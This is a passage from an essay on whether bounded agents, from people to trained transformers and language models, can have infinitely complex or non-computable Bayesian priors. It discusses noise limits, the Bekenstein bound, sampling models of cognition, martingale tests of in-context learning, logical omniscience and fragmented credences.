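Noise removes the advantage even if the agent lives forever. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen let random noise shift a machine's state after every step. They require only that the machine gives the right answer with a probability above 1/2 by some fixed margin. However small the noise, the machine can then recognize only the sets of strings that a finite automaton can, even if the machine has exact real weights and unlimited time. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory.

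Roughly, if two states are very close, noise turns them into almost the same probability distribution over new states, so the machine's later behaviour can't reliably depend on which one it was in. A bounded range of states can produce only finitely many clearly different distributions. Turing gave a similar reason for limiting his machines to finitely many conditions. The theorem assumes that the noise spreads states out smoothly, as Gaussian noise does, and that the machine's state stays within bounds.

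For example, suppose an agent reads the binary digits of its voltage by repeatedly doubling it and removing the leading digit. Each doubling also doubles any error. An error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 doublings, so the agent can read only about 20 digits.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a noiseless memory that can keep growing, so such an agent could do better. If the noise averages out to exactly zero, the agent could measure the voltage many times and average the results. Each further binary digit would take four times as many measurements. To get from 20 digits to 50, the agent would need 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, measurements, and the voltage would have to stay the same to 15 decimal places throughout.

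Icard holds that subjective probabilities are propensities to produce samples. If so, an agent could have an exact weight without reading it. A noisy neuron that fires with probability w has that propensity even if nobody can find out the digits of w. Infinitely complex priors could then be very common, but the complexity would hardly matter, because it would take around 10⁴⁰ firings to tell apart two neurons whose firing probabilities differed by 10⁻²⁰.

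### How much information fits in a head?

Physics may also limit what an agent can store. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the entropy of any system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R. Bekenstein, in *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes*, treats entropy as the capacity to store information, so the limit in bits is

2πER/(ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a brain that weighs 1.5 kilograms and fits inside a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, this gives about 4 × 10⁴² bits. By Bekenstein's estimate, all the books in the Library of Congress hold about 10¹⁵. A brain has far more room than it needs for the rule "hypothesis n gets 2⁻ⁿ", but not enough for a weight with endless digits that follow no rule.

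Gisin (2018), in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, goes further and argues that if a finite volume can hold only finite information, even the position of a marble's centre can't be a real number, since almost all real numbers contain infinite information. He suggests that only the first digits of a physical quantity have values at any given time, and that later digits get their values by chance as time passes.

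Bekenstein counts only states that a measurement can tell apart. *Universe creation on a computer* objects that a system with infinitely many states could store infinite information even if its entropy is finite, because each state could represent something different. But an agent could hardly use states that no measurement can tell apart.

Van der Lugt (2021), in *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics*, raises a better objection. To calculate the entropy of a continuous system, physicists divide its possible states into cells. This discards any digits too fine to affect which cell the system is in, so the result can't show that those digits don't exist. Van der Lugt thinks no experiment could settle the question, because measuring a digit would give it a value even if it had none before.

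Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested whether Bekenstein's limit applies to communication, using a model with a stationary sender and an accelerating receiver. They found that it holds for ordinary bits and for qubits, their quantum counterpart. It can fail for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource, unless the energy and location of both the sender and the receiver are restricted. This exception doesn't help an agent store a prior, because the digits of a probability are ordinary bits. So even if physical quantities have endless digits, the limit still applies to how many of them an agent could store and read back.

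### Setting probabilities by coin flips

An agent could also deliberately do what Gisin thinks nature does. Suppose it predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s. When it first needs the probability that a 1 follows some string, it flips a fair coin and chooses 2/3 for heads or 1/3 for tails. It stores that probability and reuses it whenever it needs it again.

For example, if the first flip lands heads and the flip for the string 1 lands tails, the agent gives the string 11 a probability of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The prior is consistent however the coins land, because the agent assigns probabilities one symbol at a time.

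If the agent went on forever and settled the question for every string, its prior would almost certainly be infinitely complex. A program that computed the prior could tell 1/3 from 2/3 for every string, so it would reproduce the infinite list of flips. The chance that any given program or English description matches the flips is zero, and there are only countably many programs and descriptions, so the prior would almost certainly have no finite description.

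But the agent never finishes. After 100 questions it has stored 100 results, which fit infinitely many computable priors and uncountably many non-computable ones.

The agent also didn't have the finished prior at the start. Two copies of the agent could be exactly alike before the first flip and still end up with different priors, because one copy's coin lands heads and the other's lands tails. If an agent's prior depends on what the agent is like, the copies had the same prior at the start, and we have no reason to think it was the prior either copy ended up with. The agent's dispositions don't give us a reason either, because before the flip neither copy was disposed to answer 2/3 rather than 1/3.

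At the start, the agent had a short rule for making priors. The possible answers to each question average 1/2, and the flips for different strings are independent, so the average of all the priors the agent could produce is the prior of someone certain that the sequence comes from a fair coin. If the agent has a prior at the start, this average is the best candidate, and it is computable.

If the laws of physics had already determined how every coin would land, then the exact state of the coins and their surroundings contained the results, and the infinite complexity was outside the agent. We could also replace the coins with a generator that turns a 128-bit key into an endless list of random-looking bits. In practice, nobody could tell this agent from the original by its answers, but a program that contains the key can compute this agent's prior.

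### An endless source outside the agent

Suppose an endless tape contains the digits of Turing's non-computable number w, and an agent reads them to set its weight on "two-headed". With the tape, the agent can find w to any accuracy by reading far enough, which no program can do alone. As with the endless lists in Lopez-Wild's theorem, each approximation depends on only a finite part of the tape.

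Computationally, reading a tape is much like having an exact weight. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that, when the time allowed grows as a fixed power of the input's length, their networks recognize the same sets of strings as Turing machines that can look up answers in an external list. (The list has to be "sparse", which means that the number of entries up to a given length also grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.)

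But the tape seems to provide evidence rather than a prior. If we swapped it for a tape with the digits of 1/π, the same agent running the same program would end up with a different weight. Similarly, someone who reads that there is a 70% chance of rain may come to believe to degree 0.7 that it will rain, but this depends on the forecast and how much they trust it. The agent itself contributes a finite rule for responding to whatever the tape contains.

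The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that things outside the head can be part of a mind. They imagined a man with a poor memory who writes everything down in a notebook and always relies on it. They counted the notebook's contents among his beliefs. One condition they considered was that he had consciously endorsed the information in the past. The agent doesn't meet this condition, because it has never seen most of its tape.

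Even if we drop the condition, a tape that already contains infinitely many digits must hold infinite information. If we count the tape as part of the agent, the agent no longer has finite memory. If the source instead produces its digits over time, as a radioactive sample might, this is the same case as the coin-flipping agent, and most of the digits don't exist yet.

### Must a rational agent do the impossible?

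Some proposed principles of rationality require an infinitely complex prior. The principle about chance that Belot examines is an example, because it requires the prior to give every computable sequence positive weight.

Coin flips make infinitely complex priors easy to produce, but they can't help an agent meet this principle. Suppose a program that flips coins, and returns its answers with probability one, had some chance of producing a prior that gives every computable sequence a positive weight. The average of all the priors it might produce, weighted by their chances, would also give every computable sequence a positive weight. But we can compute that average to any accuracy by trying enough of the possible runs of flips, and no computable prior gives every computable sequence a positive weight. So the program's chance of success is zero.

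If agents like us can't satisfy a principle, we can either reject it or say we all fall short of it. Belot would revise the principle or the account of chance behind it. He compares the demand for a non-computable prior to an account of rationality that required people to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. He also appeals to David Lewis's view that theories of chance are summaries for creatures like us to use. Belot thinks something has gone wrong if such a theory requires a prior we can't have.

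Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), which Lopez-Wild discusses, defends the study of standards that nobody can meet. Carr accepts that "ought" doesn't imply "can" for such standards. She argues that anyone who lowers the standard to suit human limits has to decide which limits count. Most people would excuse someone who can't memorize a million data points, but not someone whose reasoning is biased or delusional, even though that person may be just as unable to help it. Carr thinks only convention separates these cases, and an ideal standard doesn't need to.

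Lopez-Wild objects that if we are all irrational by the ideal standard, that standard can't distinguish a careful planner from someone who decides by horoscope. But people can miss the same standard by different amounts. If one person gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, while another gives 0.9 to each, the first is closer to obeying the laws of probability. A defender of ideals can therefore use them to compare people without blaming anyone for falling short.

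This defence is weaker for Belot's principle. We can always extend a computable prior to learn a sequence that it misses, so an agent that tries to get as close as it can to meeting the principle has no best computable prior to aim for.

David Thorstad's *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* (2024) answers Carr by drawing the line at an agent's cognitive architecture, the capacities that stay fixed over time. This includes the size of someone's working memory but not its current contents. On Thorstad's view, what is rational for an agent depends on its abilities and the effort of using them. This line isn't merely conventional, and the standard requires only what the agent can do. If an agent has enough memory to notice that 010101… alternates, and correct predictions are worth the effort, it has no excuse for treating the sequence as coin tosses. It may have an excuse for missing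 a pattern that would take a thousand years to compute.

Carr could reply that some biases may also be part of our architecture, in which case Thorstad's view would excuse them. Thorstad's view also implies that different standards apply to different agents. Even a norm as general as the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability would apply to an agent only if it had the right abilities.

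Lopez-Wild wants a standard that is the same for every agent but respects the idea that "ought" implies "can". The only limit it allows for is that agents can't compute what Turing machines can't. This limit applies equally to people, computers and dogs, and no improvement in memory or speed would remove it. Lopez-Wild concludes that agents are not required to meet a principle if no computable agent can meet it, but not that they should avoid meeting it.

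This is a good reason to reject Belot's principle as a requirement. But it doesn't establish what a bounded agent can be required to do, because many computable priors would take longer than the age of the universe to use. Lopez-Wild deliberately sets aside limits on time and memory, so the proposal rules out only some impossible demands.

We would also need to replace the principle. Some philosophers apply it only to laws of chance that the agent already considers possible. Belot thinks this version is too weak, because an agent could satisfy it by being certain that the world has no laws of chance. A better replacement might require agents to learn some computable sequences but not all of them. Belot worries that any choice of sequences would be arbitrary, but Thorstad's view suggests that we could require an agent to learn the patterns it has the time and memory to compute, when learning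 them is worth the effort.

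## Do people and trained neural networks have priors over infinitely many hypotheses?

Psychologists often model people as Bayesian learners whose hypotheses are grammars, networks of causes or logical formulas, and there are infinitely many of each. But nobody can think about infinitely many hypotheses at once. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, deals with this by distinguishing a learner's latent hypothesis space, which contains everything it can represent, from its explicit hypothesis space, which contains only what it is currently evaluating. Perfors compares the latent space to all the documents someone could produce on an English typewriter with unlimited paper, which include *The Tempest* but no poem in Russian. The explicit space corresponds to the documents typed so far, which are the only ones anyone can read, edit or discard.

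The distinction answers the common complaint that the modeller builds every hypothesis into a Bayesian model, which then only has to choose one. Jerry Fodor made a similar point about people. He argued that if we learn concepts by testing hypotheses, we must already have the concepts to state those hypotheses, and he concluded that most concepts, even "carburetor", are innate.

Perfors replies that every learner has a built-in latent space of hypotheses. If some rule explains how a new hypothesis entered this space, the rule already defined a larger space that included it. If no rule explains it, the hypothesis appeared at random, and no theory of learning could explain it further. Learning therefore means moving hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one and then weighing them. Fodor is right that we could always represent "carburetor", but we may not have been able to think about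 carburetors before learning the concept.

This is a good reply to the complaint, but a latent space alone is not a prior. A typewriter determines which documents are possible, but not how probable each one is. For a learner, the probabilities have to come from something else about it, such as how often it thinks of each hypothesis. The unlimited paper is also an idealisation. With 50 keys and room for 2,000 characters, a typist can fill a page in at most 50²⁰⁰⁰ ways, which is a finite number. A brain's latent space is infinite only if we describe the brain by its rules and ignore its limited memory.

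### A grammar for concepts

In 2008, Noah Goodman, Joshua Tenenbaum, Jacob Feldman and Thomas Griffiths proposed rules of this kind for learning categories. Their language-of-thought model treats concepts as formulas in a mental language. The learner sees objects labeled as inside or outside a category and looks for a formula that fits the labels, such as "red and large, or round". A grammar generates the formulas at random and sets no limit on their length, so the prior covers infinitely many of them.

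In a simplified version, objects have four features with two values each, which gives eight basic conditions, such as "red" or "large". The grammar picks one condition at random. After each condition, it either stops, with probability 1/2, or adds "and" or "or", with probability 1/4 each, and picks another. The formula "red" has a probability of 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, and "red and large" has a probability of 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/512, so the shorter formula starts out 32 times as probable.

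The model also allows for exceptions. Each example that a formula misclassifies divides the formula's likelihood by eᵇ, where b measures how much the learner trusts the labels. Suppose "red" misclassifies one example and "red and large" classifies every example correctly. If b = 3, the mistake divides the likelihood of "red" by about 20, and "red" is still more probable than "red and large". If b = 4, it divides it by about 55, and "red and large" becomes more probable.

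Goodman and his colleagues compared their model's answers with people's in several well-known experiments. In one, people learned two categories from five examples of the first and four of the second, and then classified objects they hadn't seen before. Across the experiments, the model agreed well with the average answers and with those of individual participants.

The good fit doesn't show that people have an infinite prior. Four features with two values each allow only 16 kinds of object, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide these into members and non-members. The infinitely many formulas include endless repetitions, such as "red" and "red or red". If we add up the weights of the formulas that make the same division, we get a prior over 65,536 hypotheses that makes exactly the same predictions as the prior over formulas.

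The grammar is still the better explanation, because a few rules produce all 65,536 weights. The same rules work if the objects gain a fifth feature, which raises the number of possible divisions to about 4.3 billion. An infinite prior can therefore be the simplest description of how someone learns, even though no experiment with these objects could distinguish it from a finite one. The uniform prior is likewise the simplest description of how an agent with two counters learns.

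### How wording changes the hypotheses people consider

People often come close to following Bayes' rule when a task lists the hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) explains both results with a single process. A person starts with one hypothesis, thinks of another and compares them. If the new hypothesis is more probable, the person moves to it. If it is half as probable, they move to it half the time, and so on. They estimate the probability of a group of hypotheses as the share of steps spent on its members. This process is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The estimate approaches the correct probability after many steps, but after only a few it depends on which hypothesis the person started with.

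For example, suppose an object hidden in a room is an armchair with probability 0.5, an apple with probability 0.1, a lamp with probability 0.2 or a rug with probability 0.2. Its name therefore starts with "a" with probability 0.6. At each step, the person considers one of the other three objects at random:

| Starting point | Chance of being at an "a" word after one step | After two steps | After many steps |
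|---|---|---|---|
| Armchair | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Apple | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| An object drawn with the right probabilities | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Someone who starts at "apple" accepts whichever alternative comes to mind next, because all three are more probable, and two of them don't start with "a". Someone who starts at "armchair" rejects most alternatives. So mentioning a typical example should raise the estimate for the whole group, and mentioning an unusual one should lower it.

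Dasgupta and colleagues tested this prediction on 59 people recruited online. Participants imagined that a friend could see a scene and had named one object in it, such as a pillow. They had 20 seconds to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the scene was to contain an object from some group, such as objects whose names start with "a". Some questions named only the group. Others first listed three typical members (an armchair, an alarm clock and an apple) or three unusual ones (an arch, an airplane and artichokes), followed by "or any other object" starting with "a". All three wordings describe the same group, so the answers should have been the same.

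Each participant answered nine questions, three with each wording. Typical examples raised the average estimate and unusual ones lowered it. The differences were 4.5 and 5 times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

If examples only reminded people of possibilities they would otherwise have missed, unusual examples would raise the estimate too, so the decrease is good evidence against that explanation. But processes other than Metropolis–Hastings could also explain the decrease. Unusual examples might distract people from typical ones, as Steven Sloman and colleagues suggested in 2004.

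The model fitted this experiment and a second one best with 230 steps per answer. Many of those steps return to the same hypothesis, so a person considers fewer than 230 different hypotheses. These come from a much larger space, since the best-fitting model assumes six hidden objects, and 1,000 kinds of object would give about 10¹⁵ possible sets of six. But the catalogue of objects is finite, so this experiment doesn't test for an infinite prior either.

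### Estimating from a few samples

Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argued in 2016 that the brain might do Bayesian inference without ever calculating a probability. It would draw hypotheses at random, with the more probable ones coming up more often, and base its judgments on the sample. Taken literally, this has the awkward implication that someone who draws only five samples should often say an event is certain or impossible, since all five will often agree.

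Jian-Qiao Zhu, Sanborn and Chater suggested in 2020 that people correct for the size of the sample. One such correction is Laplace's rule, (h + 1)/(N + 2), where h is the number of the N samples in which the event occurs. With ten samples, the average answer for an event with probability p is then 1/12 + (10/12)p, which is 0.83 when p is 0.9 and 0.17 when p is 0.1.

This makes a prediction about sums of people's answers. By the laws of probability, both of these should be zero:

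P(rain) + P(wind) − P(rain and wind) − P(rain or wind)

P(rain and wind) + P(rain and no wind) − P(rain)

The first sum adds two answers and subtracts two, so the extra twelfths cancel and the average should be zero. The second adds two answers and subtracts one, which leaves an average of 1/12, or about 0.08. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already reported in 2014 that the first kind of sum was close to zero on average and the second was positive.

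Their own explanation was that people count remembered cases and misread some at random. If the chance of misreading a case is 1/12, the average answer is again 1/12 + (10/12)p. So we can't tell from these averages whether people correct a small sample or count with errors.

Better evidence for sampling comes from asking the same person twice. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that the average of two guesses from one person is more accurate than a single guess, though averaging two people's guesses helps more. Both results make sense if each guess depends on a new sample that partly resembles the last one. A second guess would add nothing if people reported a stored number.

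The experiments support the view that people consider a few hypotheses at a time, drawn from a space too large to list. They also count against the view that people choose from a fixed stock of remembered hypotheses, because people can form new concepts by combining familiar conditions. Whether this process gives people an infinite prior depends on whether we ignore the limits of memory. If probabilities are propensities to produce samples, as Icard proposes, a brain has no propensity to produce formulas too long for it to hold. It would need unlimited memory, with the same rules, to have a propensity to produce every formula in Goodman's grammar.

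### Training a network on a chosen prior

With neural networks, researchers can choose the prior and then check whether the network uses it. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Samuel Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers draw a hypothesis from the prior, use it to generate data, and train the network to predict part of the data from the rest. They repeat this with new hypotheses, often millions of times.

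To see why this works, suppose we generate 1,200 sequences of three coin tosses and draw a new bias from the uniform prior for each. About 400 sequences start with two heads, and about 300 of those continue with a third. During training, the network pays a penalty of −log q whenever it gave probability q to what happened. If it gives heads a probability of q after two heads, its total penalty on these sequences is

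−300 log q − 100 log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = 3/4, the value Laplace's rule gives. The network never receives the biases and doesn't need to store them. It only has to learn the best prediction after each run of tosses.

Müller and colleagues trained networks that matched the predictions of Gaussian processes almost perfectly. Noah Hollmann and colleagues used the same approach for TabPFN, described in *Nature* in 2025. They trained it on millions of artificial tables, and it fills in a missing column in real tables of up to 10,000 rows. It classified data better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

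But training doesn't determine which prior the network learned. A prior over two coin biases can match a uniform prior's predictions for three tosses, and a prior over 501 biases can match them for 1,000. A network trained on runs of those lengths would therefore get the same data, on average, from either kind of prior, so the data can't show that the researchers' program drew from an infinite one.

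In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs to approximate the Solomonoff prior. The networks learned strategies they could use on other prediction problems. They can't match the Solomonoff prior exactly, because a program can run a trained network but no program can compute that prior.

### How close the match is, and where it ends

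In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested networks on problems where they could calculate the exact answer. They used a hidden one-to-one function from 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15, to the same 16 symbols. With probability 1/2, the function is a rotation, which adds the same number to every symbol, wrapping around from 15 to 0. Otherwise, it is chosen at random from all 16! (about 2 × 10¹³) such functions. The network receives input-output pairs one at a time and has to predict the next output.

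The first pair fits some rotation whatever the function is. A second pair that fits the same rotation is 15 times as probable under "rotation" as under "random", because a random function could have given any of the 15 remaining outputs. This raises the probability of a rotation from 1/2 to 15/16. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by another 14 and raises the probability to 210/211, or about 0.995.

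Dalal and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each prediction in bits and compared it with that of the exact answer. A network with 2.8 million parameters was off by 0.12 bits on average, and one with 152 million was off by 0.005. A network could have the right amount of uncertainty and still favour the wrong outputs, so the researchers also worked out the probability that the smaller network implicitly gave to "rotation", which was off by 0.04 on average. There are over seven million possible functions for each of the smaller network's parameters, so it can't store a separate weight for each function.

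The match disappeared when the symbols' meanings changed with every sequence. A key at the start gave the new order, so an exact Bayesian would have done just as well as before. The small network's error rose to 1.28 bits, and even a network with 316 million parameters had an error of 1.17 bits. Another network learned to read the key perfectly, so the difficulty was in using the key to do the addition. A network trained on ordinary numbers did even worse on the changing symbols, with an error of 1.42 bits.

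Changing symbols caused no trouble when the special functions paired symbols off, so that if 3 becomes 8, then 8 becomes 3. A network can detect that pattern without using the symbols' order, and its error was only 0.009 bits.

These hypothesis spaces are all finite. But in an earlier study, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), Dalal and colleagues report that transformers also closely followed the exact answer in regression, where the unknown quantities can take any real value.

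The failure with changing symbols also affects which prior we say the network has. Under the researchers' prior, renaming the symbols doesn't change how much anyone can learn. The network's predictions fit that prior only on the kind of data it trained on. On other data, its predictions fit a different prior that nobody chose.

### Do language models predict as a Bayesian must?

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its predictions define probabilities for whole texts. In that sense it has a computable prior over text. The prior is finite because the model can only process texts up to some length. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for a million of them, there are 10 to the power of 5 million full-length texts. It is harder to say whether the model also has a prior over hypotheses about the world, such as how biased a coin is.

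Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed a test called the martingale property. If someone has a prior over a coin's bias, imagining future tosses shouldn't change their prediction on average. For example, after 7 heads in 10 tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 8/12. Suppose we use the rule to generate an imaginary eleventh toss. It lands heads with probability 8/12, which raises the next prediction to 9/13, and tails with probability 4/12, which lowers it to 8/13. The average is

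(8/12) × (9/13) + (4/12) × (8/13) = 104/156 = 8/12

so the imaginary toss makes no difference on average.

Falck and colleagues showed language models 50 tosses of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and had them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 further tosses, the predictions drifted more often. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with numbers from a bell curve. They concluded that this kind of learning is not Bayesian.

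They also explain that long runs are a harsh test because a model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. The models, which also included Llama 2 and GPT-3, are now several generations old.

Even a clear failure wouldn't show that a model has no prior. Someone who is certain that heads and tails alternate also fails the test. After tails, they give heads a probability of 1 on the next toss and 0 on the one after that. They are still Bayesian, but the order of the tosses matters under their prior. The failures therefore rule out only priors under which order doesn't matter, such as a prior over a coin's bias. Failing the test is still a defect when the tosses really are independent.

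Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order affects the predictions, and ask how much worse this makes them. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.75, but the model gives 0.7 when the observations come in one order and 0.8 when they come in another. The average of the two is exactly right. Using only one of them increases the penalty −log₂ q by an average of about 0.01 bits per prediction. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits compared with an exact Bayesian. (Chlon and colleagues mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution to keep the models from giving any outcome a probability near zero.) A model can therefore predict almost as well as a Bayesian with a prior over biases, even though the order of the observations affects the model's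 predictions and would never affect the Bayesian's.

Results on ordinary questions are also mixed. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers included. Llama 3.1's probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. On one set of common-sense questions, its accuracy was 50% when it started with no earlier answers and 78% when the researchers first supplied five answers it had given separately. Its accuracy with ordinary questioning was also 78%.

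But settling down is weak evidence for a prior, because copying has the same effect. Suppose we repeatedly draw a ball from an urn of coloured balls and put it back with another of the same colour. On average, the chance of drawing each colour stays the same from one draw to the next, so the urn passes the martingale test even though its draws carry no information about anything outside the urn. Kim and colleagues also say that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

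Other studies compare changes in a model's stated or implied probabilities with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the rule more closely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models follow it less closely over long interactions.

### Calculating with a prior

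Models compute posteriors much more accurately when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented protein classes and experiments that no model could have seen. They gave the models the prior, the probability of each experimental result and the results so far, and asked for the posterior over eight classes. By the end, models that didn't reason gave the correct class, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, and one matched the Bayesian's performance throughout.

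In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but without a way to run one, it sometimes output invented results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

This shows that the models can apply Bayes' rule to a prior they are given, as a person can with pencil and paper, but not that the prior is their own. When Filbry and colleagues asked models for their own probabilities of future events, the answers depended on whether related questions were asked in the same conversation. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the answers broke the laws of probability in over half of the cases for almost every model and type of question. For example, a model might give a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% than at least 90%. When the questions were asked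 in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the laws in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30.

A reasoner with one prior over future events would give compatible answers in both settings, because a question is not evidence about the film. The models instead seem to construct a fairly coherent set of probabilities within each conversation. No single prior over events fits all the answers, though the models could still have a single prior over text, since different conversations are different texts.

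Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions with animals. They describe the space of possible animals as infinite, although there are finitely many species, just far too many to list in each answer. The model therefore kept a short list, and after each question it removed animals that no longer fitted and added new ones. With reasoning, Gemma 4 updated its probabilities fairly consistently over about ten questions.

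However, Bayes' rule doesn't cover adding an animal to the list, any more than it covers a person thinking of a new theory. The consistency test compares probabilities only among animals on the current list, so passing it doesn't show that the model had already given the new animals a probability.

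## Does a bounded reasoner need a fixed prior at all?

A bounded reasoner can manage without a fixed prior, but it loses some of the guarantees a fixed prior provides. One reason to consider doing without is that new hypotheses, such as the animals that language models added to their lists in Twenty Questions, have no probability until someone thinks of them. Another is that the reasoner may not have worked out what its hypotheses imply, even when it has listed them all.

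Leonard Savage illustrated the second problem with a bet on a remote digit of π. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the ten-billionth decimal digit is a 7. Most people would value it at about $1. But the digit follows from the definition of π, and the laws of probability require a person to be certain of everything that follows logically from what they know. Under those laws, the ticket should be worth either $10 or nothing to them, and finding out which could take more effort than the prize is worth.

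Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) notes that the effort of calculating is only one version of the problem. In other cases, nobody knows a method for settling the question, or a method exists but the person deciding can't access it.

### Coherence about what a person has worked out

Hacking proposed that a person's credences have to be coherent only across the possibilities they haven't yet ruled out. Pettigrew (2020) develops this into a full theory in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*.

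Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is equivalent to "A or B", but they haven't noticed. They give A a credence of 0.6 and C a credence of 0.3. A bookmaker could sell them a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents and buy a $1 ticket on C from them for 30 cents. They lose 30 cents if A and C are both true or both false, and $1.30 if only C is true. They would gain 70 cents if A were true and C false, but that is impossible because A implies C.

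By the usual betting argument, these credences are irrational because the person is bound to lose. On Hacking's view they aren't irrational yet, because the person still thinks it possible that they will win. Once they notice what C means, their credence in C must be at least as high as their credences in A and in B, and no higher than the two added together. If they later discover that A and B can't both be true, their credence in C must equal the sum. The ordinary laws of probability start to apply one at a time, as the person does the reasoning behind each.

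Such a person may have no definite prior over the possibilities. Pettigrew only requires their changes of mind to fit some set of weights that agrees with their old credences. Suppose they give A and B a credence of 1/2 each, and then discover that A and B can't both be true. Pettigrew's rule allows them to keep A at 1/2, because their old credences fit a prior with no weight on "both". It also allows them to lower A to 1/6, because the same credences fit a prior with 0.4 on "both", 0.4 on "neither" and 0.1 on each sentence alone, and ruling out "both" leaves A with 0.1 of the remaining 0.6.

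Pettigrew answers the worry that Hacking's proposal excuses people who never bother to think. He uses a theorem of I. J. Good's about when information is worth gathering. Suppose the $10 ticket on the digit of π costs $2. Someone who gives each digit a probability of 1/10 expects to lose $1 by buying it, so they decline. If they computed the digit first, they would have a 1/10 chance of finding that the ticket wins and gaining $8, so the calculation is worth 80 cents to them. They should do it if it costs less than that, and otherwise their ignorance is reasonable. Rationality would require an agent that could calculate without effort to be logically omniscient. Pettigrew can therefore keep an ideal standard of the kind Carr defends while making everyone else's duties depend on the effort involved, as Thorstad does.

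The person in this theory never accepts bets that lose in every case they consider possible. But a bookmaker who knows more logic can still be certain of taking their money, as the one with the tickets on A and C was.

### Several priors in one head

Everyday standards require people to draw obvious conclusions. Nobody who understands the words should think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". But *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) shows that a single set of credences can't respect every obvious inference without also respecting difficult ones. In a proof with a thousand steps, each step may follow obviously from the one before. If credence never falls from one step to the next, anyone certain of the first line must also be certain of the theorem, however surprising it is.

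Elga and Rayo's solution is to give one person several probability functions, each for a different situation. They compare two people who are trying to complete a word that ends in "MT", with four blanks in front. Both know how to spell "dreamt" and, if asked, would say at once that it is an English word. Only one of them thinks of it while looking at the blanks. The other has the information for answering a question about "dreamt", but not for solving the puzzle. We can describe this person with a table that gives a coherent probability function for each situation. In any situation, they should choose the option with the highest expected value according to that situation's function.

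Thinking moves a person from one situation to another. In one of the paper's examples, John Watson can pay £5 for a ticket that is worth £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence amounts to "it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both", which is a contradiction. If Watson looks only at the whole sentence, he might give it a probability of 0.3 and value the ticket at £30. He can also postpone the decision and examine the parts. As he attends to each part, a small piece of logic becomes obvious, and he conditions all his probability functions on it. After a few steps, the sentence has probability zero in every situation, and he declines the bet.

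This theory replaces the single prior with a family of priors. Each prior is coherent, so each decision makes sense in its own situation, but the priors need not be coherent with one another. Someone could sell the struggling puzzle solver a bet while "dreamt" is in view and buy it back for less when it isn't. The language models whose forecasts agreed within a conversation but not between conversations had much the same weakness.

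Elga and Rayo also acknowledge a regress, which affects Pettigrew's use of Good's theorem as well. Working out whether a question is worth thinking about takes thought, and so does working out whether that thought is worthwhile. At some point the agent has to act without having considered whether its last deliberation was worth the effort.

### Leaving room for new theories

A bounded reasoner leaves some hypotheses unconsidered, as well as some logic unfinished. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection with precautions and a 20% chance without them. All five dishes she tests are positive, a result 3.2 million times as probable without precautions as with them. But the result also makes her consider for the first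 time that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case they would come out positive whatever she tested.

Wenmackers and Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", which reserves some probability for theories that nobody has proposed yet. When someone proposes a new theory, it gets part of this reserve, and the ratios between the old theories' probabilities stay the same.

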